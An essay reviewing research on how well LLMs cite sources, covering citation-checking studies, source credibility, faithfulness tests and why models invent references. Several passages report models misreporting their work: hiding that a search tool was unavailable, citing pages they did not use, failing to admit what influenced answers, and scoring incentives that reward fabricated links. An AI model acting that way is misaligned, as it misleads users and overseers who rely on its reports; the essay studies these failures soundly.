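Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, applied the procedure to medicine. Their program, SourceCheckup, splits each response into statements and compares them with the cited sources. They tested seven models on 800 questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of responses. For GPT-4o with web search, the sources did not support about 30% of statements, and nearly half of responses had at least one unsupported statement.

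Those two figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in some responses. If each response had five statements, and each statement independently had a 30% chance of being unsupported, only 17% of responses would be fully supported. More than half were, so some responses must have contained several unsupported statements while many contained none. A tester should therefore report the share of fully supported responses alongside the share of supported statements.

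Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an article by four of the researchers about an earlier run, describes how they validated the program. Doctors and GPT-4 reviewed the same hundreds of statements and sources. GPT-4's judgments matched the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other.

This is good evidence that the judge was usable, but it does not show that GPT-4 was better than a doctor. A consensus removes some individual mistakes, so it is easier to agree with. Suppose three doctors and the model all have the same error rate, each making independent mistakes on 10% of yes-or-no cases. Any two doctors will agree 82% of the time, but the model will agree with the majority of the three about 88% of the time.

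The earlier run also used a looser pairing rule than Liu and colleagues did. A statement passed if any source in the response supported it, even if the chatbot had cited that source for a different sentence. In the housing example, page A could therefore count as support for a claim about rent subsidies anywhere in the answer.

In one error from that run, GPT-4 with web search recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction. The page it cited discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current both ways and use less of it. A checker who compared only topics would have passed the citation, because the answer and the page were both about defibrillators.

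### Working links and unsupported claims

Onweller and colleagues, who work at the accounting and consulting firm PwC, published their test of deep research agents in May 2026. They describe using 130 questions from two existing benchmarks, DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with links in the text. A program then extracted every sentence and its links, fetched the pages and ran three checks:

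- *Link works*: does the address return a readable page?
- *Relevant content*: is the page about the same topic as the claim? An LLM judge decides.
- *Fact check*: does the page support the facts, numbers and dates in the claim? An LLM judge decides, and the claim scores zero if the page contradicts it, does not mention it or leaves the judge uncertain.

In the table, "Reports" is the share of questions for which the model produced a report with valid citations.

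| Model | Reports | Link works | Relevant | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
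| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Excluding the three open models (Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B), at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39–77% of claims. The clearest case is GPT-5.4, where only one of 2,159 links failed but fewer than half of the claims passed the fact check.

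The number of questions is uncertain. With 130 questions, a model could produce reports for 121 (93.1%) or 122 (93.8%), but no whole number of reports gives 93.3%. Every percentage in the "Reports" column fits 30 questions or a multiple of 30. If there were 30, Pixtral Large's score rests on five reports, and small differences between neighbouring models in the table mean little.

### Does more searching make citations worse?

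Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. The table gives the share of claims that passed the fact check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Over the same range, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models became overloaded with information. They report an average fall of "approximately 42%", which is the mean of a 62-percentage-point fall for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point fall for Claude. Relative to their starting scores, GPT-5.4 fell by 79% and Claude by 28%, an average of 53%.

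The two models' scores also fell in different ways, which the average does not show. Claude's score declined fairly steadily. GPT-5.4's fell by 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, by 9 between 10 and 100, and by 20 between 100 and 150. Some of those differences may be due to chance. Onweller and colleagues do not state how many claims they checked at each setting, but a score of 78.6% could be as few as 11 out of 14, in which case a single claim would move the score by seven points.

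The decline has another possible explanation besides overload. A model that can make only two calls will probably write a short report with a few simple claims, each taken from a page it has just read. With more calls, it can attempt longer reports and harder claims, so the share of supported claims can fall even as their number rises. Separating the two effects would require a fixed set of claims for every report to cover. The experiment does show that letting these two models search more did not make their citations more reliable.

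### How the grading rules affect the score

Several features of the test could make the models look worse than they were, including how the program assigns links to sentences. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program also applies it to every earlier sentence in the passage that has no citation. Suppose a paragraph has three sentences and one link at the end, and the linked page supports only the last sentence. Liu and colleagues would record one good citation and two uncited sentences, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 33%, whereas Onweller and colleagues would record three citations, two of them bad, for a score of 33%. Onweller and colleagues' fact check therefore doesn't distinguish missing citations from misattribution.

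The program also judges each link separately. In the housing example, pages A and B each support half of the sentence about subsidies and shelters, so both fail under a strict reading. Only the link to the council minutes passes, so the answer scores 1/5, or 20%, compared with a citation precision of 60% under the rules of Liu and colleagues.

For the relevance check, the judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, perhaps 800 words. Onweller and colleagues do not say whether the fact check had the same limit. If it did, any figure deep in a long report would have counted as unsupported, and policy figures often appear there.

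At least one rule, however, made the check more lenient, because a claim could pass if the page was "consistent" with it, even if the page did not support it. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the fact check by reviewing 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand, but they do not report how often the judge was right.

Other research suggests that the problem is real but that the worst scores may overstate it. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared 761,495 citing sentences from ten search-augmented models with the pages they cited. It found that 30.6% of the citations misrepresented their source, with rates ranging from 12.3% to 44.9% across models. That is lower than the 45% average failure rate for the leading models in the PwC test, but the study counted only the two lowest grades on a five-point scale as failures, and it tested ordinary search answers instead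 of long research reports.

A claim can also appear unsupported because of a citation mistake, even if the chatbot didn't invent it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open-source research systems, in which several models pass notes to one another before one of them writes the report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the model that writes the report introduced 84.7% of the errors in final reports. About 31% of that model's errors were hallucinations, meaning statements that its notes did not support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as a missing link or a link to only some of the sources the sentence relied on. These results come from only 20 research tasks, and the automatic labels matched human ones exactly for 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

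A chatbot may have had the right source but failed to cite it, or it may never have had one. The difference matters for fixing the system, because adding a link the system already has may correct a citation mistake. It matters less to readers, who can't tell from the page which happened.

### Why numbers are hard to check

A checker has to match more than the digits to verify a figure. The grading instructions in *LOOMSUM* (2026), a study of summaries of text and tables, require the right value, measure, entity, unit, direction and reporting period. For the $12 million for home repairs, only the reporting period is wrong. A checker who only searched page C for "12" would find the figure and wrongly confirm the claim.

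The meaning of a number in a table depends on its row and column labels, which may be far from the number. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) therefore counts a copied value as an error if it comes from the wrong row or column. Fact-checkers can reduce such errors by recording exactly where each figure comes from. In *SciLens* (2026), a system for checking scientific claims, a model must state the row, column, cell value and unit before it gives a verdict.

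General citation tests may not cover budget figures presented in tables. Seo and colleagues, for example, removed citations whose text consisted only of a table, so their results are less informative about these figures than about prose.

Many official accounts are PDF files, and some are scanned paper. A program that extracts the text can lose the layout of a table or miss a figure. *AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with 928 test citations to pages of forms, letters and reports, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol as checkers. When the checkers received only extracted text, they recognised between 58.5% and 78.6% of the citations that supported their claims. When they also received an image of the page, they recognised 90–91%.

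This kind of error can seriously distort an audit. Suppose 80 of a chatbot's 100 citations support their claims, and the checker recognises only 60% of those. It will count 48 citations as supporting their claims, plus any it wrongly accepts. Most web pages are easier to read than scans, so the effect on a typical chatbot test should be smaller, but it could be large for questions about local government accounts.

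Automatic rules for flagging bad citations also need a human check. Qian and colleagues collected 2,468 citations from real model answers for which their program had not found the answer on the cited page. They reviewed the 914 cases in which at least one of their checking systems had disagreed with the program. The cited page supported the claim in 450 of them, almost half.

A table headed "thousands of dollars" shows $82 million as 82,000, so a checker who sees only that row may reject a correct claim or accept one that is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Rounding causes similar but smaller problems. An account that lists $81,963,400 supports "$82 million" but not "$82.0 million exactly".

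**Derived totals.** Sometimes no source contains the number because the chatbot calculated it. In *CryptoAnalystBench*, Eswaran, Golev and colleagues (2026) examined claims in long reports by five models on cryptocurrency markets. Between 62% and 75% of the claims appeared directly in the retrieved material, and another 23–33% could be derived from it by adding up figures or other simple reasoning. The models invented fewer than 6%. A checker who accepted only claims that appear directly in a source would have rejected between 25% and 38% of each model's claims, even though the sources supported most of those.

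Checkers have to judge whether a source supports a figure calculated from it. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of the *Lord of the Rings* films, which run for 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The total is 558 minutes, but a reader has to know that the trilogy consists of these three films and assume that all three times are for the cinema versions. Likewise, pages A, B and C list $50 million, $18 million and $14 million for 2024. They support a total of $82 million only if the city has no other housing programme, and none of the three pages shows whether it does. The best citation for a total is a page that states it. If there isn't one, the chatbot should cite a source for every part and show the sum.

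Ordinary code can then check the arithmetic. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a system for finding errors in scientific papers. Two models from different companies each list the numerical statements in a paper and quote the passage that contains each number. Code, with no language model involved, then runs 11 kinds of check on the statements both models found, such as adding up the rows of a table or recalculating a percentage. In the housing answer, the three programmes add up to $80 million instead of $82 million, which would alert the tester to the wrong figure for home repairs before anyone opened a source.

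### Citations that return the exact passage

Much of this work is finding the right place in a long document. Some systems reduce it by returning the passage along with the link. For example, Onweller and colleagues describe Anthropic's Citations API, which links a model's statements to exact character positions in the source documents, whereas ordinary search annotations point only to a whole page.

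Having software copy the passage from the document by its position rules out invented quotations, an error that Rao and colleagues left for separate study when they tested web addresses. It also makes checking faster, because the tester reads a few lines instead of a 300-page budget. Gao and colleagues chose 100-word passages for ALCE partly because people can verify them more easily than whole pages.

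An exact quotation can still not support the claim. A system could quote page C exactly ("Home repairs, 2023: $12 million") but cite it for a sentence about 2024. The passage may also come from a draft budget or an outdated edition.

A short passage can mislead by leaving something out. Hirsch and colleagues checked passages that two research systems, AI-Q and MS-Agent, had copied word for word from web pages. In 3.8% of cases for AI-Q and 6.4% for MS-Agent, the passage had lost necessary context, so the full document did not support it as it stood. A row from a budget table is especially likely to mislead in this way, because the year and the unit are usually in the heading. A tester should therefore read the passage first, then the heading, the notes and the lines around it.

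Passages can also help the model that writes the answer. Hirsch and colleagues gave the model that assembles AI-Q's reports original passages instead of other models' notes, and told it not to use uncited information. Citation recall rose by 5% and precision by 3 to 7 percentage points, and the quality of the reports did not fall. The gains are modest, probably because the model still has to choose the right passage and describe it correctly.

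## Judging whether the source is a good one and whether the model used it

A page can exist and support a claim but still be a poor source for it. After a citation passes the earlier checks, testers still need to judge whether the chatbot should have cited a better source and whether it took its answer from the cited page at all.

### What makes a source good for a policy fact

Suppose again that a county's audited accounts show that it spent $42 million on road repair in 2024. A chatbot gives that figure but cites four other pages, all of which state it:

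| Cited page | Problem |
|---|---|
| A newspaper article about the accounts | It is a *secondary* source, so the reporter may have introduced an error. |
| The county's preliminary accounts | The audited accounts have *superseded* them, even though this figure happens to match. |
| A press release from a road builders' association | The publisher has an *interest* in how much the county spends on roads. |
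| A blog post based on the newspaper article | It *repeats* another cited source, so it adds no evidence. |

The usual rule is to cite the primary record, because every copy is a chance for a mistake, as the German ministry's table of OECD data showed. But the rule has exceptions. A county has an interest in looking well run, which is one reason to prefer audited accounts to its own announcements. A good secondary source can be more useful for comparing countries if it explains which measure of spending it uses. An old edition is the right source for a question about what the government first reported.

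Someone who counts links would credit this answer with four sources, but the newspaper article and the blog post both draw on the audited accounts, and the press release may too. A tester should trace each figure to its origin and count the origins.

### Rating sources by type

Tracing figures by hand is slow, so large studies rate the type of page or its publisher instead. The biggest is the one by Seo and colleagues, who found that 30.6% of citations misrepresented their source. They use the term *verified misguidance* for citations that mislead even though the page is real and accessible, and they grade three kinds of failure:

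- *Fidelity*: the answer distorts what the page says.
- *Suitability*: the type of page is not credible enough for the subject. A wiki or forum gets the highest grade for programming and the lowest for medicine.
- *Alignment*: the purpose of the page conflicts with what the user needs, as when a chatbot cites an advertisement to answer a factual question.

Seo and colleagues took 400 questions from each of 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects such as law, medicine and personal finance. They put all 11,200 questions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity during the same 15 days in March and April 2026. GPT-4o mini did the grading, and its grades agreed well with those of human graders on samples of 200.

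Sources were unsuitable in 27.1% of citations and misaligned in 5.1%. Blogs and social media made up 29.2% of citations, companies 21.1%, official institutions 17.5% and research 8.8%. The share of unsuitable sources was 38.3% in high-stakes fields such as medicine and finance, and 21.1% in other fields. Together, the published figures imply that about 53% of all citations failed in at least one way.

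Models that chose better sources often described them less accurately. GPT-5 misrepresented 42.3% of its sources, compared with 12.3% for Claude Haiku, but only 8.0% of GPT-5's sources were unsuitable, compared with 30.1% of Claude Haiku's. Seo and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of failure are statistically independent, because the share of citations that failed in all three ways (0.42%) is what chance would produce. Their own breakdown contradicts this, because it implies that 6.6% of citations were both misrepresented and unsuitable, whereas independence would give 8.3%.

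Models from the same company had similar shares of unsuitable sources, which suggests that the company's search tool largely determines which pages a model cites. At Perplexity, for example, this share was nearly the same for the reasoning and standard models, even though the reasoning model misrepresented 18.0% of its sources and the standard model 34.1%. Seo and colleagues could not test the search tools separately from the models, so the search tool's role is an inference.

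The researchers could download only 58% of the cited pages. Forums and social media sites blocked them most often, so the true share of unsuitable sources is probably higher than 27.1%. The researchers call all their failure rates lower bounds, but there is no evidence that models misrepresent the missing pages more often than the downloaded ones.

The main weakness of this method for policy facts is that it grades pages by type. An outdated official table gets the same grade as the current one, and a ministry's press release may score as well as its accounts. Official pages can also disappear. One model cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment, an ideal source for a question about climate projections, at an address that had shut down months earlier.

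A reader can't judge the sources from the answer. When Seo and colleagues asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs.

### Credibility and support together

An answer can agree with an unreliable page, so some researchers measure both whether a source supports the answer and whether the source is credible. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) used 100 claims that fact-checkers had already debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. They put each claim to four assistants using six prompts, three written as if by a user who wanted to check the claim and three as if by a user who believed it.

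They rated publishers using Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets, and counted government and research sites as credible. A language model then checked each claim in the replies against the cited pages.

| Assistant | Sources per conversation | Credible sources | Unreliable sources | Claims supported by any cited source | Claims supported by a credible source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
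| Perplexity | 6 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 86.0% | 81.1% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80.0% | 1.1% | 74.1% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 75.2% | 2.3% | 82.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 84.5% | 75.5% |

GPT-5 ranked second on support from any source but third on support from credible sources, so a test that ignored credibility would have ranked it higher. However, the last two columns are not fully comparable. A claim supported by a credible source is also supported by some source, so the last column should never be higher than the one before it, but for Qwen Chat it was higher on three of the five topics. The two measures must be based on different sets of claims or on separate judgments, so gaps of a few points between them mean little.

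How often a chatbot cites a disinformation site depends on how many sources it cites as well as on their quality. GPT-5 cited at least one such site in 15% of conversations and Perplexity in 3.5%, but GPT-5 also cited more than three times as many sources. If Perplexity had cited 20 sources per conversation, with the same risk per source, about 11% of its conversations would have included a disinformation site.

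Together, the assistants cited about 130 disinformation sources on the war in Ukraine, and roughly three quarters were Russian propaganda outlets. Forum AI's audit of policy answers also found that chatbots cited state-controlled media.

In the 58 of 600 conversations in which GPT-5 switched to its slower "thinking" mode, 85.8% of its sources were credible, compared with 69.8% in the rest. GPT-5 switched modes automatically, so the difference may partly reflect which questions triggered the switch.

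### Supplying the sources instead of searching for them

If the search tool is the weak point, testers can bypass it and give the model good sources. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tried this with 15 models in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. The models had to predict the rating that PolitiFact gave a political claim, on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The main comparison covers 6,137 claims.

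The score, *macro F1*, combines precision and recall for each of the six ratings and averages the results, so rare ratings count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1. Without search, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3, and reasoning models scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised the score by 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4o mini, but Gemini 2.0 models scored lower with search.

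DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by their access to the right information, not by how they reason about it.

The experiment doesn't show this, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. When the database returned six or nine summaries, the one for the claim in question was among them 98% of the time, so the model usually only had to pick out the correct rating. A fairer test would use summaries that give the evidence without the verdict.

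Search had a similar advantage. DeVerna and colleagues call its benefits moderate, but it raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, to about 0.77. GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its replies, so it would probably do worse on a claim that nobody has checked. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

The two GPT models with search cited fact-checking sites most, followed by news outlets and government websites. PolitiFact was the most cited site, and FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press and CNN were near the top. Nearly 99% of the sources with a rating from NewsGuard, a company that grades news sites, counted as generally credible.

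The mix of sources leaned left, even without PolitiFact. But DeVerna and colleagues measured a site's lean by which party's supporters had shared it on Twitter between 2011 and 2022, which describes its audience, not its accuracy. For a spending total, a chatbot can avoid a dispute over the source's lean by citing the government's accounts.

### English sources for questions in other languages

The source a chatbot finds most easily may describe a slightly different fact. Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots on BBC News stories in February 2026 and recorded which websites the chatbots cited. English Wikipedia was the most cited overall, although five of the six BBC services publish in other languages. Nine of the ten most-cited sites were mainly in English.

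English Wikipedia was also the most-cited site for questions in Hindi, ahead of every Hindi news outlet, but it made up only 3.1% of citations. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% accuracy, compared with 89–91% in the other languages.

One error shows how the two findings may be connected. A BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a chatbot that answered 10% after finding an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%. Suzgun and colleagues attribute 32.7% of errors to sources like this, which cover the right topic but give different details. In another 38.8%, the chatbot failed to find relevant material. Chatbots are prone to the same mistake on policy questions. In one case, a source gave a country's crude oil imports when the question was about its total imports.

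Access to publishers also affects what chatbots cite. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its replies, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The BBC restricts automated copying of its pages, so a company that respects those restrictions will cite it less, however good its search tool is. Claude still answered 90% of the questions correctly, presumably from other outlets' reports. A test that required the primary source would have penalised Claude for obeying the publisher. All the questions were sent from servers in the United States, which may have moved English pages higher in the search results.

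### Whether the model used the source

A model can answer from memory and then look for a page that agrees, so even an ideal source may have had no effect on the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) call this *post-rationalization* in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*. They define a citation as *correct* if its source supports the claim. To be *faithful*, it must also name a document that the model retrieved and that influenced the claim.

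If a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that says so, the citation is correct. But it is faithful only if the page affected the answer, which a reader can't determine from the answer and the page alone.

An experiment can, by changing the source while keeping the question fixed. Suppose a tester gives a model the county's audited accounts, and the model answers "$42 million" and cites them. The tester can then do two things:

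- **Remove the source.** The tester asks again without the accounts. If the model still answers $42 million, it did not need them.
- **Alter the source.** The tester changes the figure to $47 million in a copy and asks again. If the answer changes to $47 million, the model follows the document. If it stays at $42 million, the figure came from somewhere else.

The two tests can give different results. A model that remembers the figure but defers to the document will pass the second test, even though the first suggests that the document made no difference. The altered figure must also be believable, because a model should reject an implausible one, such as $42 billion for one county's roads. Answers vary between attempts, so the tester has to repeat each request several times.

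In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) used removal to test whether models admit what influenced them. They gave eleven leading models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told the models to state what they had relied on. When a model agreed with the suggestion, the researchers asked the question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the same answer at most once, and as not influential if it did so three or four times.

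Nine of the eleven models acknowledged a suggestion that had influenced their answer in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also credited the suggestion in 65% of cases where it had made no difference. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 55% and 23%. These results concern suggestions from users, and the models may acknowledge the influence of web pages more often. Still, the results show that asking a model what it relied on cannot replace the experiment.

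Altering a source shows whether a model used it only if the change ought to affect the answer. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested seven open models on legal questions. In one task, they replaced the name of a court case with "Doe v. Roe", and the models changed their answers at most 21.7% of the time. But the unchanged surrounding text may have contained all the information the models needed. In another task, the researchers swapped the article of the European Convention on Human Rights that the question was about. Two articles can lead to the same verdict, so they regard cases where the correct verdicts differ as the cleaner test. For a spending figure, the tester should change the number itself, not the document's title.

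Wallat and colleagues proposed altering sources, but in their experiment they instead planted words from an answer in documents that did not support it. They used Command R+, a model Cohere built to answer from documents. For example, they added the name "Carl Weathers" to a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. When they asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model gave the right name and cited the Nixon text among its sources.

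When the model repeated its original statement, it cited the planted document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant to the question but the model had not cited it before, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

Wallat and colleagues overstate this result when they say that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The 57% is a share of documents they had tampered with, not of the model's ordinary citations. Most of the planted documents also failed to support the claim, so an ordinary support check would catch citations to them. The experiment shows that one model often chose citations by matching words, but it doesn't measure how often a correct citation is unfaithful.

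For most readers, it is enough that the cited source supports the answer. Someone who opens the accounts and finds $42 million can rely on the figure, wherever the model got it. An exception is when the reader suggests the answer. If someone asks "Wasn't it $42 million?" and the chatbot agrees, its agreement is evidence only if it would have given the same figure without the hint.

A developer needs faithfulness because sources change. Suppose the county corrects a figure in its accounts from $42 million to $44 million. A model that reads the accounts will give the new figure, while one that answers from memory will keep giving the old figure and citing the accounts. Before the correction, the second model would have passed every support check because its answer matched the source.

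Wallat and colleagues suggest that when a model answers from memory, the answer should either state this or leave out the citation. Common scoring rules discourage both options, because citation recall counts a factual sentence without a link as a failure.

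## Why models invent and misuse citations

Models invent references by filling in a familiar citation format with details they never learned. When they misuse a reference, the page is usually real but doesn't support the claim attached to it. Researchers have proposed several causes for both errors, with support ranging from a mathematical proof to conjecture.

### Learning the form without the facts

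In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. It sees enough references to learn what one looks like, but it sees most individual references rarely or never. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues illustrate the result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). In May 2025, they asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation.

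| Source | Title | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2002 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning | Harvard | 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games | MIT | 2007 |
| The real dissertation | Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2001 |

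All three invented titles would look normal in a bibliography. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that pretraining leads to such errors even if the training text contains no mistakes. Their proof compares writing with an easier task:

1. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and sort them into the two kinds.
2. Any language model can do this. It labels a statement valid if it gives that statement more than a certain probability.
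3. A model that rarely wrote errors would therefore also be good at sorting.
4. Some facts follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. Nobody can sort statements about them without having seen the facts, so a model will also write errors about them.

The proof puts a lower limit on the errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − miscalibration

A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the second term is about 0.5%. If a model sorts 10% of statements wrongly, its error rate when writing will be at least 19.5% minus the miscalibration. Miscalibration is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it rates as likely and their actual share of the training text. This gap is usually small after pretraining, because a model with a large one could improve its predictions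 just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

The sorting error depends on how many facts the model has never seen, which is hard to count directly. Kalai and colleagues estimate it from the number of facts that appear exactly once, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 mentions of official reports with their web addresses, and 200 of those reports are mentioned only once. The chance that the next mention is of a new report is then about 200 in 1,000, or 20%. By the same reasoning, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

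The full theorem subtracts an allowance for sample size. With 10,000 training examples, the allowance is about 90 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. With 100 million, the allowance is about 1.5 points.

For citations, the argument applies only to details that follow no pattern. A model can learn how NCES numbers its tables and work out the address of an edition it has never seen, but it can't work out the eight-character code in an OECD address. The argument also doesn't explain invented references to famous works. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the earlier paper behind this theory, Kalai and Santosh Vempala note that publications tend to appear more than once in training text, so pretraining gives a model no statistical reason to get them wrong. The argument better fits a reference to a county's road budget, which perhaps only one page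 linked to.

Models invent more references on narrower topics in economics and on less-studied mental disorders, which fits the theory. This support is indirect, because outsiders can't count how often a given report appears in a commercial model's training text, so they can't check whether the predicted rate is right.

The proof also doesn't make errors inevitable in a finished chatbot. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never invent anything. The proof's lower limit on errors wouldn't apply to it because it would be badly calibrated as a model of text. Developers can train a chatbot to say "I don't know" too, so the proof alone doesn't explain why it guesses.

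### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it useful and accurate. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after this training because developers judge them by tests that reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies on a scale of 1 to 10, and the grading instructions suggest that an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply containing an invented fact.

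Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, and scoring it to match. A right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, then

expected score of answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which is a slip, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

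| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

If wrong answers aren't penalized, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than not answering. This remains true with web search, because guessing still improves the model's expected score whenever a search is inconclusive.

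The incentive can be even stronger for citations, because a grader who doesn't open a link will reward a fabricated one as if it were real. Suppose a model is 10% sure of an address, and it earns one point for a link the grader accepts and loses three for a fake the grader catches. If the grader checks every link, including this one has an expected score of −2.60. If the grader checks one link in five, the expected score rises to 0.28, so the model does better by including it. With this penalty, even a link that is certain to be fake has a positive expected score if the grader catches fewer than a quarter of the fakes.

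The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but its effect on real training is less certain. Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under both scoring rules and compare the results. Developers also optimise for more than benchmarks, and a company that wants reliable citations could reward abstention in its own training however public benchmarks score it.

### When the model can't read the source

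Retrieval was clearly a large part of the problem in the federal spending trial. Mendoza and colleagues suspect that one cause was pages that load their figures with JavaScript. Such pages also take a lot of resources to copy in bulk, and developers typically leave them out of the training text, so a model that fails to read one during a search may not have learned its contents in training either.

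Some databases have no page for a particular figure, only a form that produces it on request. Some publishers, including the BBC, block automated readers. When a model can't retrieve a figure, it can report the failure, use a secondary source, or give a figure from memory and cite the official site anyway. The chatbots in the trial responded in more than one of these ways. A model's training affects whether failed retrieval leads to a false citation.

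OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a developer's report on the testing of a new model, describes a test that isolates that choice. OpenAI gave its models tasks that would normally require a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final reply failed to mention that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

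Both models had the same broken tool, so the gap must come from how OpenAI built and trained them. A tenfold gap doesn't show how often either model did this, since the rates could be 50% and 5% or 1% and 0.1%. OpenAI also ran the test without the standard instructions its products use to discourage such deception, so ChatGPT users may see it less often. A tester can run the same check on any chatbot by switching off search and asking for a recent figure with a source.

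### Joining a fact to the wrong page

A model can retrieve the right document and still cite the wrong one. For example, it might read a county's accounts for 2023 and 2024 and take the right figure, $42 million, from the 2024 accounts, but cite the 2023 accounts. Both documents come from the same office and have nearly the same title and layout, so little in the text distinguishes them.

Small error rates add up in a long report. If a model has an independent 5% chance of citing the wrong page for each fact, a report with 20 cited facts has a 64% chance of containing at least one misattribution. This may partly explain why two models' citations supported fewer of their claims when Onweller and colleagues allowed more searches.

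The best evidence comes from Hirsch and colleagues, who observed the step where each error occurred. In one system, most of the report-writing model's errors were citation mistakes, not invented statements.

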